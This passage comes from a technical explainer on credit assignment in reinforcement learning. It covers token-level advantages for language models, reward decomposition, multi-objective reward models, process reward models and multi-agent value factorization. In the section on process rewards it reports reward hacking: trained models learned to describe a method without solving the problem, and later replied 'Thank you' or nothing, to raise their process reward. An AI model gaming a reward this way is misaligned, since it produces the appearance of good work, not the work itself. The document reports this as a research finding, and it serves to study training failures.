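With a fixed baseline policy, the expected total credit is the agent's expected return minus a constant, so the best policy is unchanged, for the same reason as with shaping.

Li and colleagues instead use the agent's current policy as the baseline during training. The original episode and the fully replaced one then have the same expected return, so the expected total credit is zero for every policy and can't be used to rank them. Subtracting the fully replaced episode's return doesn't change the *policy gradient*, the average direction in which training changes the policy, because that episode contains no information about which action the agent chose in a state.

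This argument covers updates that credit every action with the whole total, but not updates that credit each action with only its own share. On the skill branch, the last action's credit is ⅜ for the right choice and −⅜ for the wrong one, a difference of ¾, although the returns differ by 1. The missing ¼ is in the first action's credit, which depends on the last action. An algorithm that evaluates the last action by its own credit, as theirs does, would still learn the right choice in this game, but from a weaker signal.

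#### Results

Li and colleagues compared their method with ten others, including PPO and RUDDER, on small artificial tasks, one of which was a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck game. Without added noise, several other methods did as well or better. With noise added to every reward, the new method succeeded more often than all the others. They explain that the original episode and the replay share much of the same noise, which cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. That benefit comes from the comparison with a replay and would not require the credits to have a fixed total.

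In another task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting an immediate reward worth about half as much as the delayed one. Every run began with one successful episode in memory. The new method was the only one that still learned with more than 10 steps, but it needed a memory that favoured episodes with large credits. It needed fewer episodes, but it replayed each one 16 times, so it didn't save simulation overall. The method also requires a simulator that can restart from earlier states, which many real tasks don't have.

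### Credit for the tokens of an answer

Language models present the same problem when the only reward is for a correct final answer. A common training method, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's own reward. Every token in an answer gets this difference, called the advantage, as its credit. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) considers this workable for a single chain of reasoning. Such uniform credit is much less informative for agents that take dozens of turns, since a crucial choice of tool gets the same credit as routine formatting.

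If the model writes an answer without using tools, the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token, so chance plays no part after the choice. If the grader also always gives the same answer the same reward, all the luck terms are zero, and the tokens' true advantages already sum to the right total, which is the reward minus the expected reward for the prompt. The luck terms can be nonzero when the model searches the web or runs a program whose result it cannot predict.

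Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of solving a problem at the start, 0.7 after its first step and 0.6 after its second, and then finishes correctly with its third. The advantages of the three steps are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, which sum to 0.6. The second step's advantage is negative because it made success less likely, even though the final answer was right.

#### Estimating the advantage of each step

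VinePPO, a method from 2024, estimates these chances directly. According to Zhang, it samples several continuations from points within an answer and records how often they succeed. A step's advantage is the change in the estimated chance of success over that step. If the method uses the same estimate for the end of one step and the start of the next, the advantages automatically sum to the final reward minus the estimate for the prompt.

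The separate credits can still be wrong. If the chance after the first step in the example is estimated at 0.9 instead of 0.7, the first two advantages become 0.5 and −0.3. They still sum to 0.2, so checking the total would not reveal the error. More continuations would reduce such errors but require more computation.

Zhang reports that VinePPO improved on its own PPO baselines on two sets of mathematics problems. Later methods are designed to use fewer continuations. SPO estimates advantages only for longer segments of reasoning, and TEMPO branches the answer into a tree so several paths can share the same beginning.

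SPRO instead removes each step in turn and measures how far the chance of a correct answer falls. Training with SPRO was reportedly 3.4 times as efficient as with GRPO. Its credits don't add up to a fixed total, and they have the OR problem, like other leave-one-out scores.

#### Dividing a fixed amount of credit

Other methods start with the credit for a whole response and divide it. According to Zhang, SCAR treats segments of the response as players and estimates their Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

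*ARCA* is designed for models trained by adjusting an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters, while the original parameters stay fixed. Its token weights sum to 1, with more weight on tokens where switching the adapter on makes a larger difference to the model's last internal representation. The weights show where training has changed the model, which isn't necessarily where the model made the choice that led to a right or wrong answer.

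*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses token weights to train models to make better use of stored information about a user. It scores a response separately for different kinds of error, such as relying on an irrelevant memory or ignoring an important one. To find which tokens a group of memories affected, it removes those memories and measures how much each token's probability changes. It then multiplies the advantage by token weights that average 1, so the response's mean advantage stays the same.

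If a four-token response has an advantage of −2 and the method assigns ¾ of the blame to the third token and ¼ to the fourth, full redistribution gives the tokens credits of 0, 0, −6 and −2, which still average −2. In a 1,000-token response, the same rule could multiply one token's credit by 1,000. Cao and colleagues limit such extremes by ignoring weak signals and combining the new weights with an even split.

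An answer's total credit scales with its length when the token weights must average 1, but not when they must sum to 1. With equal weights and an advantage of 1, a fixed sum gives each token 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. A fixed mean gives each token 1 in both cases, so the longer answer gets ten times as much total credit.

The theorem about redistributed rewards doesn't justify either choice. After a designer moves a reward, the learning algorithm still judges an action by adding up the later rewards, whereas a method that divides an advantage among tokens updates each token using only its own share. A token with a weight of zero gets no update from that answer, even if it was decisive. With non-negative weights, a single advantage also can't give positive credit to one token and negative credit to another, so these weights could not represent the bad second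 step in the earlier example.

#### Changing the total to shorten answers

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a method unrelated to SHAP, uses potential-based shaping. It divides a solution into segments and estimates the potential at each boundary by making the model answer immediately, several times, and recording how often it is right. A constant discount factor would guarantee that the extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. *SHAPE* deliberately gives up this guarantee by lowering the factor for longer segments, from 1 to a minimum of 0.9. At 0.9, a segment that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 earns only 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04 instead of 0.1.

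This favours shorter solutions, as intended. To prevent the model from writing short wrong answers, Ai and colleagues add the reward for a correct answer to every segment and give the shaping reward a weight of 0.3. They prove that with any weight below 0.5, every correct solution gets more total credit than every incorrect one. The total credit no longer equals the return, because a correct answer with eight segments receives the final reward eight times.

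Within a segment, tokens where the model was more uncertain get more credit. The token weights average 1 before Ai and colleagues limit extreme values, so the segment's mean credit stays roughly the same.

Ordinary cancellation also removes an incentive to make mistakes and then correct them. If the potential falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and returns to 0.5, the shaping rewards of −0.3 and 0.3 cancel. An earlier method, MRT, gives each segment a bonus based on the final reward minus the current potential. In a successful solution, the bonus is proportional to 0.8 at a potential of 0.2 but only 0.5 at a potential of 0.5, so a detour through a bad state can increase the bonus. Ai and colleagues found that drops in potential became steadily rarer with SHAPE but spiked late in training with MRT. This fits their explanation, although the two methods differ in other ways.

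### What the comparisons isolate

The closest comparison in *ARCA* holds the total fixed and changes only the split. It trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using the same adapter size and number of sampled answers for each rule. In every case the weights summed to 1:

| How the weights are set | Accuracy with one answer | Solved in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
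| Even split | 0.620 | 0.675 |
| Fall in uncertainty after the token | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Adapter's effect (ARCA) | 0.590 | 0.680 |
| Change from the original model's probability | 0.565 | 0.670 |
| How unexpected the token was | 0.520 | 0.650 |

The even split had the highest accuracy with one answer. But each rule had only one training run, and the even split's lead over ARCA was six of the 200 test problems. The lowest-scoring rule concentrated credit as much as an even split over about 5% of the tokens would. With the sum fixed at 1, each of those tokens would get about 19 times what it would get from an even split over all tokens. This may have contributed to the poor result, but the rule based on falling uncertainty was almost as concentrated and did well.

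Ai and colleagues compared SHAPE with GRPO and MRT on three models. Its average accuracy was between 2.6 and 3.8 percentage points higher than GRPO's, and its answers were 23% to 32% shorter. Replacing its length-dependent discount factor with a constant 0.9 made answers 13% to 22% longer on two sets of competition problems. That result supports changing the total when the designer wants a different policy, in this case one that gives shorter answers. Cao and colleagues also report better overall results than GRPO on three models, but their method changes both the reward categories and the division among tokens.

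None of these experiments isolates the effect of fixing the total. To test that, researchers would have to keep the relative weights within each answer the same and vary only the total credit between answers. Multiplying every credit by the same constant would not be enough, because it would mainly change the size of the training steps.

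## Totals built by adding reward components or step scores

Designers often score several parts of a task and add the scores to get a total reward, instead of starting with a delayed reward and dividing it. The reward for a delivery robot, for example, might be the sum of its scores for safety, speed and cost. These scores add up to the reward by definition, but that doesn't guarantee that their sum is a good guide to action or that the separate scores explain what the robot does.

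### Adding Q-values under one policy

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposes an agent made of several subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values, and a central arbitrator chooses the action with the highest sum of Q-values across subagents.

The Q-values add up exactly if they all describe the same policy. Suppose the reward is R = Σ wᵢRᵢ, where each component Rᵢ has a fixed weight wᵢ. Then, for any policy,

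Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a).

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the full proof. The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the components are correlated. The result holds for every state and action, however strongly the actions interact, because the formula divides the reward by type, not by action.

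The expectations must all cover the same future, though. Suppose an agent stands between two goals, one on the left and one on the right. Reaching either goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The reward has one component for each goal. If the designer computes each component's Q-values as if the agent would later act only for that component, waiting looks better than going to either goal:

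| Action now | Separate plans: left and right components | Sum | One plan (go left next): left and right components | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 and 0.9 | **1.8** | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 |

The 1.8 is the sum of values from two futures that cannot both happen. After waiting, the agent faces the same choice, so it waits again and never earns anything. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an *attractor*. With goals worth r₁ and r₂, the agent gets stuck when the discount factor is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). If the goals are worth the same, any discount factor above 0.5 is enough. Choosing randomly between tied actions wouldn't help, because waiting has a strictly higher total than any other action.

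The general cause is the inequality

Σᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

Adding up each component's highest action value can count a different action for each component, but the agent can take only one. The sum is correct when a single action is best for every component, but it overstates the value of states where the components disagree.

#### Which policy to value

Laroche and colleagues tested several remedies in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 pieces of fruit worth 1 point each and two ghosts that take away 10 points on contact. They gave each possible fruit position its own component. With separate plans and a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close.

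Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made the same method nearly optimal because distant fruit then had little influence. But it also made the signal from distant fruit so weak that a little noise in the rewards could hide it. Computing every component's values for the policy that the whole agent would follow was more reliable. This did nearly as well without noise, and it did better with noise even when its noise had 100 times the variance. Laroche and colleagues prove that this approach leads to the best overall policy if every component has access to the full state. They have no such guarantee when each component has access to only part of it, although learning still converged in all their experiments.

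Component values can add up exactly and still produce a poor policy. Laroche and colleagues also computed each component's values for a policy that moves at random. Those values add up correctly, but a random policy often runs into ghosts, so an agent that relied on them was too cautious near ghosts and rarely collected all the fruit.

Russell and Zimdars had found a similar difference between two standard learning algorithms. *Q-learning* updates a value by assuming the agent will take the best action next. When each subagent uses it separately, "best" means best for that subagent, and the combined behaviour is suboptimal. *Sarsa* uses the action the agent actually takes next. All the subagents then value the same policy, and the agent as a whole learns the optimal policy.

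Separate plans do have a practical advantage, because their values are easier to learn. On a five-by-five grid with five pieces of fruit, Laroche and colleagues trained networks on the correct values of 1,000 states. With so little training data, the sum of separate plans led to better play than the exact overall values, though in theory it should have led to worse. The exact values were harder to learn because they depend on the best order for collecting all the fruit, while the separate ones depend only on distances. The advantage tended to disappear as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors appeared.

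### Explaining an agent by its reward components

Component Q-values can also show why an agent prefers one action to another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the rejected action's Q-value from the chosen action's for each component. These differences add up to the agent's overall preference, so the attribution is complete, with the rejected action as its baseline.

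Suppose a robot prefers one route to another by 3 points, made up of +4 for safety, +3 for speed, +1 for comfort and −5 for cost. To shorten the explanation, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set is safety and speed, which total 7. They then report the smallest set of disadvantages that makes each of those advantages necessary. Here that set is cost, because neither safety nor speed alone would outweigh it. The three remaining terms add up to 2 rather than 3, but they are enough to show why the robot preferred that route.

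Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this on a grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. An agent whose components had separate plans stopped just below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would end the episode, but the bars for the agent's Q-values showed that the gold component still predicted a reward for every action that kept the episode going. This was the waiting problem again, and the overall Q-value alone would not have revealed it. They also prove that an algorithm that updates every component using the best overall action learns both the optimal policy and the correct component values.

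In a second test, the agent had to land a spacecraft. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that shaping rewards, such as those for low speed and for being near the landing pad, dominated its decisions, while the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence. Under potential-based shaping, the agent's actions cannot affect the total shaping reward, so two actions in the same state would have equal shaping components. A large difference between them therefore means either that the component estimates are wrong or that the shaping isn't neutral and may be changing the policy.

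Separate components also allow simple checks. One agent had large positive Q-values for components that could only be penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these values to small errors early in training that later updates had amplified.

#### A test with 124 people

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such bars help people who aren't experts in AI. The 124 participants had neither majored in computer science nor taken an AI course. They watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, where it gained points for attacking enemies and lost them for harming its allies or itself. One group saw only the game. The others also saw bars for six types of reward, saliency maps of what the agent responded to, or both. Before each decision, participants predicted what the agent would do, and at the end they described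 how it worked.

The group with both displays gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw only the game (p = 0.005), but the groups with only one display did not. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen the bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximized its score, 36 had seen the bars.

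Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars showing the components of the agent's Q-values, noticed that it seemed "paranoid" about harming its allies. Its Q-values included large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned these values with Sarsa while sometimes choosing actions at random, and some of those actions hit allies. By the time of the study, it had stopped taking random actions, so the components added up to the overall Q-value of a policy it no longer followed.

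The explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's next action, and predictions didn't improve over the session. On three decisions, people who saw both the saliency maps and the bars were the least accurate, and people who saw neither were the most accurate. On another, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong, because the correct prediction depended on how much the agent attended to its own health, which only the saliency maps showed. Some participants who saw both displays also complained of too much information.

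### Named scores in language-model reward models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much people would like an answer. Most produce a single number. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, which first produces 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then uses the prompt to give the scores non-negative weights that sum to 1. Safety can therefore count for more when the prompt is a dangerous request than when it is a mathematics problem.

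Ideally, a user could see, for example, that 40% of an answer's score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, and then remove the part for length. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model of the same size. Named scores therefore need not reduce accuracy, though this result doesn't test whether the breakdown is right.

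#### When the scores are correlated

If two scores always rise and fall together, preference data cannot determine their separate weights. Suppose helpfulness and correctness have equal scores in every training example. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same totals as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, although helpfulness gets 90% of the credit in the first case and 10% in the second.

Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's scores were strongly correlated with verbosity. They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen so that the adjusted score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. If an answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, and the multiple is 0.5, its adjusted helpfulness is 2.5. An analyst could report this as 2.5 for helpfulness, or as 4 for helpfulness and −1.5 for verbosity. Both give the same total,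 but only the second shows that the reward model penalizes length. The adjusted scores could still favor length on particular kinds of prompt, because the correlation is zero only over the whole dataset.

Correlation isn't always a fault. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes that scores for separate qualities generally rise with overall preference, because better answers tend to be better in several ways. Removing everything that correlates with length could therefore also remove some real quality.

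Human ratings have a similar ambiguity. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. Perceived factuality had almost no association with a measure of the text's information content. A "factuality" score trained on such ratings could therefore depend largely on length.

A named score's contribution to the total is exact in one sense, because setting its weight to zero while keeping the other weights fixed changes the total by exactly that amount. But the breakdown doesn't show which features of the answer produced the score, and looking inside the network doesn't easily reveal them. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) splits the output of ArmoRM and another reward model exactly among their attention and MLP layers, much as direct logit attribution does. The layers' shares had almost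 no rank correlation with the effects of patching those layers in ArmoRM (−0.03) and a negative correlation in the other model (−0.26).

#### Adding rewards before comparing answers

Adding scores also discards information during training. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a group of answers, then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, even though the better answer now earns both rewards. The paper's method, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

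GDPO can also separate answers with equal totals, a distinction that, as *BalCapRL* (2026) proves, GRPO cannot make. Suppose four answers earn these rewards:

| Rewards for format and correctness | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

The correct answer gets more credit under GDPO because correctness is rarer in this group. That is an improvement if the developer added the rewards only for convenience. But if the developer meant one unit of format to be worth one unit of correctness, GRPO's equal credit is consistent with the total, and GDPO changes the intended weighting.

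Liu and colleagues report better results than GRPO for tool use, mathematics and programming, including up to 6.3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics for one model. They also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one, however the two are weighted. Giving the easy reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better, though it meant the total was no longer a plain sum. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, notes that the reward with the largest scale dominates when a method adds the rewards first.

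### Adding up scores for reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Developers had used such models successfully to choose the best of many answers, but training on their scores often went wrong. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the standard practice of judging each step by the sum of its own score and all later scores.

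They give a nine-step answer to a mathematics problem. The first three steps only discuss how to approach it, and the other six attempt a solution but make mistakes:

| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (discussion) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (discussion) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (discussion) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
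| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under summation, training makes the discussion more likely and all the solution steps less likely, including the two with positive scores. The model can also raise its total from 2.54 for the full attempt to 2.71 by stopping after the three discussion steps. Further discussion steps at 0.9 each would raise it without limit. Cheng and colleagues observed this in training, where models learned to describe a method and never carry it out.

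#### The worst step as the total

Their alternative is to value a solution by its lowest-scoring step, as developers usually do when choosing among answers with these models. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0. In the example, the first seven steps all become less likely.

To avoid rewriting the training program, Cheng and colleagues transform the scores and then add them as usual. The new score for step i is

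rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

This is a *softmin*, which gives lower scores more weight. As the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its full score and every other step gets 0. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, the nine transformed scores sum to about −0.66, close to the minimum of −0.70. Despite the paper's title, the method still adds up step scores, but the total no longer grows with the number of good steps.

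They trained three base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One version used only process scores and another used only an *outcome reward*, worth 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A third used process scores throughout and added the outcome reward for a random 10% of the problems. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics tests, using the best checkpoint from each run:

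| Base model | Before training | Process scores, min-form | Outcome reward only | Min-form plus 10% outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With summation, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average accuracy had dropped to about 30, well below where it started. Adding outcome rewards for 10% of the problems did not prevent this. With the min-form return, process scores did about as well as outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy on one test with about 30% as many training steps.

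The combined version has the highest average for every model, but one test accounts for most of its lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 82.5 on that test, while the other two versions each scored 60. On the other four tests, all three versions average between 45 and 46. For Qwen2.5-7B, the combined version still leads without that test.

#### What the minimum doesn't prevent

The min-form return removes the incentive to add more high-scoring steps, because another step can never raise a minimum. But it still rewards stopping early, because an answer with almost no content gives the process reward model little to score low. In the example, the discussion alone has a minimum of 0.75, while the full attempt has a minimum of −0.70.

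At about training step 270, models trained only on process scores began to write replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. Their process rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores each step without information about whether another step follows, so it can give a pleasantry a high score. Combining the min-form return with outcome rewards on 10% of the problems kept training stable.

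Another version learned to write its whole solution as one very long step because its baseline subtracted the average score per step. This penalized answers with more steps even when their total scores were equal.

### Summation without completeness

Nothing in the method required the step scores to add up to the result, so the collapse isn't evidence against requiring credits to do so. The scores in the example add up to 2.54, while the outcome reward can only be 0 or 1. The process reward model was trained to score whether each step was correct, and a correct remark about strategy can get a high score without bringing the solution any closer. Adding such scores creates a new objective, which the model being trained learned to maximize.

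Completeness would have ruled out that total. If each step's reward were the change in the predicted chance of success, as in return-preserving redistribution, discussion that didn't raise that chance would earn nothing. A solution that stopped without an answer would need a final correction to bring its total down to 0. Even with poor predictions, adding discussion would not raise the total. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a version with this constraint, so their results show only that one unconstrained sum failed and that a different total worked better.

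*Implicit process rewards* build the equality into the scores. According to Cheng and colleagues, they resemble the reward in direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that derives a reward from a language model's own probabilities. In DPO's formula, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward for a whole response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

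where π is the trained model, π₀ is a fixed reference model and β sets the scale. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

r(x, y) = Σₜ β log [ π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ].

Each term can serve as the reward for one token, and a step's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. For example, if β is 1 and the trained model makes three successive steps 2, ½ and 3 times as likely as the reference model does, the steps have rewards of 0.69, −0.69 and 1.10. These add up to 1.10, the logarithm of 3, which is also the reward for the whole response.

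The sum is exact for any pair of models, including an untrained π, so it doesn't show that the learned reward matches whether the answer is right. The total also has no fixed upper limit, so padding can still raise it if the trained model assigns the extra text a higher probability than the reference model does. Training has to tie these totals to real outcomes, and Cheng and colleagues note that methods with implicit rewards still rely heavily on checking final answers. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a model trained with one such method, averaged 48.9 on the same five tests, compared with 49.3 for min-form process scores on the same base model. The two differ in more than how they assign credit, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of step score is better.

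## Splitting a team's value among agents

When several agents share one reward, the training program has to work out which of them deserved it. For example, if two robots fetch parcels and the team gets 5 points per delivery, the reward is the same whichever robot made the delivery. Developers often train such agents together and then run them separately. The training program can use everything the agents observe and do, but a running agent has only its own observations.

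Separate choices also avoid an enormous search. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, joint actions, but each agent has only five of its own to compare. This is safe if the actions that look best to the agents individually also form the best joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this condition *individual-global-max* (IGM). Leaving out the observations, it is

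argmax Q(a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(aₙ)).

Here Q is the team's Q-value, Qᵢ is a value that agent i computes for its own actions, and argmax returns the action or actions with the highest value.

### Adding up individual values

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) proposed the simplest way to satisfy IGM in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Their method, VDN, makes the team's Q-value a sum:

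Q(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

Each term in the sum depends on only one agent's action, so the sum is largest when every agent takes the action that maximizes its own term. The agents get no individual rewards. Training adjusts their individual values only through the sum, until the sum predicts the team's return.

VDN assumes that the agents' values add up to the team's Q-value, whereas the Q-values of reward components in the previous section add up by the definition of an expected value. VDN's assumption can fail even when the reward is a sum of one term per agent, because the reward one agent receives later may depend on what another does now. IGM then holds for the function the network has learned, but not necessarily for the team's true Q-values.

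Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-player tasks in small mazes. VDN did much better than agents that each learned separately from the team reward, and better than a central learner that chose joint actions. The central learner could produce what they call a lazy agent, where one agent learned something useful and the other learned to do nothing because its exploration hindered the first. VDN didn't always prevent this by itself. On the hardest version of an object-fetching task, the agents also had to share network weights.

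### A game that no sum can represent

Son and colleagues use a small game to show what a sum of the agents' individual values leaves out. Two agents each choose one of three actions. The team gets 8 if both choose action 1, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) derive the individual values that VDN would learn in such a case, in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. If the agents explore independently, the best fit is

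Qᵢ(aᵢ) = average result when agent i chooses aᵢ − (n − 1)/n × overall average.

When every pair of actions is equally common, the average reward is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 for action 1, −4 for each other action, and −4.44 overall. Subtracting half the overall average from each action's average gives −3.11 for action 1 and −1.78 for the others.

| Who chooses action 1 | Payoff | Best additive fit |
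|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 8 | −3.11 − 3.11 = −6.22 |
| Exactly one agent | −12 | −3.11 − 1.78 = −4.89 |
| Neither agent | 0 | −1.78 − 1.78 = −3.56 |

Both agents therefore avoid action 1, and the team gets 0 instead of 8. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on this game with fully random exploration, it estimated the best pair's value at −5.42, fairly close to the exact additive fit of −6.22, and its agents chose a pair worth 0.

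As with AND and OR, the same shares have to work for every combination, here all nine pairs of actions. If the total is the sum of the agents' shares, an agent that switches to action 1 must change it by the same amount whatever its partner does. In the game, the switch adds 20 if the partner chooses action 1 and subtracts 12 if it doesn't. The best additive fit uses the average, (20 − 12 − 12)/3 = −1.33, which has the wrong sign when the partner chooses action 1, the case where switching gives the best pair.

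That average depends on how the partner behaves. If the partner chooses action 1 with probability p, then action 1 earns 20p − 12 on average and any other action earns −12p, so action 1 is better when p is above ⅜. Under uniform exploration p is ⅓, which is slightly too low. A team that already cooperates most of the time learns values that favour cooperating. If both agents prefer other actions and try action 1 only when exploring at random, p never exceeds ⅓ and they keep preferring the other actions.

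### Giving up the sum but keeping IGM

QMIX, which Rashid and others introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with any function that never falls when an individual value rises:

Q = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent.

A *mixing network* computes f, using non-negative weights that depend on the state of the environment. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), which deals with teams of language-model agents, explains why this satisfies IGM. If one agent switches to an action it values more, the team's value cannot fall. Switching each agent in turn to the action it values most therefore produces a joint action at least as good as any other.

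QMIX can represent both AND and OR, which a sum cannot. It still can't represent the three-action game, because the same change of action by one agent can raise or lower the team's reward depending on what the other agent does. After training on the game, QMIX assigned about −8.08 to all five action pairs that include action 1 and about 0 to the other four, so its agents also ended up with a reward of 0.

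An increasing function that gives the best pair 8 and every other pair −6 would have done better. It leads both agents to action 1, and its total squared error over the nine pairs is 288, compared with 320 for a function that gives −8 to the five pairs and 0 to the rest. QMIX's failure here therefore came partly from training, which settled on a worse fit than the constraint allows.

#### QTRAN

Son and colleagues' own method, QTRAN, learns the team's Q-value with a separate, unconstrained network. The individual values only have to satisfy

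ΣQᵢ(aᵢ) − Q(a) + V = 0 for the joint action made of the agents' own best choices, and ≥ 0 for all others.

V corrects for what the agents cannot observe, and it can be zero in this game. The sum therefore has to equal the team's value for only one joint action and may be too high for the others. After training, QTRAN's individual values added up to 8.00 for the best pair and to between 1.92 and 6.13 for the pairs worth −12. The sums for those pairs are far too high, but the best pair still has the highest sum, so the agents choose it.

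QTRAN enforces its conditions with penalties during training, so a trained network may violate them. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) corrects a common reading of the QTRAN paper, whose proofs show that the conditions guarantee IGM, but not that the method can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

#### QPLEX and QFIX

QPLEX, from 2021, does cover all of these functions. It uses each agent's shortfall from its own best action,

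Aᵢ(aᵢ) = Qᵢ(aᵢ) − max Qᵢ,

which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. QPLEX multiplies the shortfalls by positive weights that can depend on the whole joint action, and applies several further transformations.

Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that one weight is enough. The simplest version of their method, QFIX, is

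Q(a) = b + w(a) · ΣAᵢ(aᵢ), with w(a) > 0.

The team's value reaches its maximum, b, exactly when every shortfall is zero, so IGM holds. For any other joint action, a suitable weight can make the team's value as far below b as the task requires, so the formula can represent every function that satisfies IGM. In the three-action game, suppose b = 8, action 1 has a shortfall of 0, and the other actions each have a shortfall of −1. If exactly one agent chooses action 1, a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. If neither does, a weight of 4 on each agent's shortfall gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0.

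In their experiments, Baisero and colleagues used an equivalent form that adds a correction to an ordinary sum of the agents' values. Suppose two agents each value action 1 at 4 and every other action at 3. The sums are 8, 7 and 6 when both, one or neither of them chooses action 1, and the corrections are 0, −19 and −6. Like a remainder term, the correction accounts for the interaction that the individual values leave out.

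| Method | When the individual values sum to the team's value | What the method can represent |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | always | functions without interactions |
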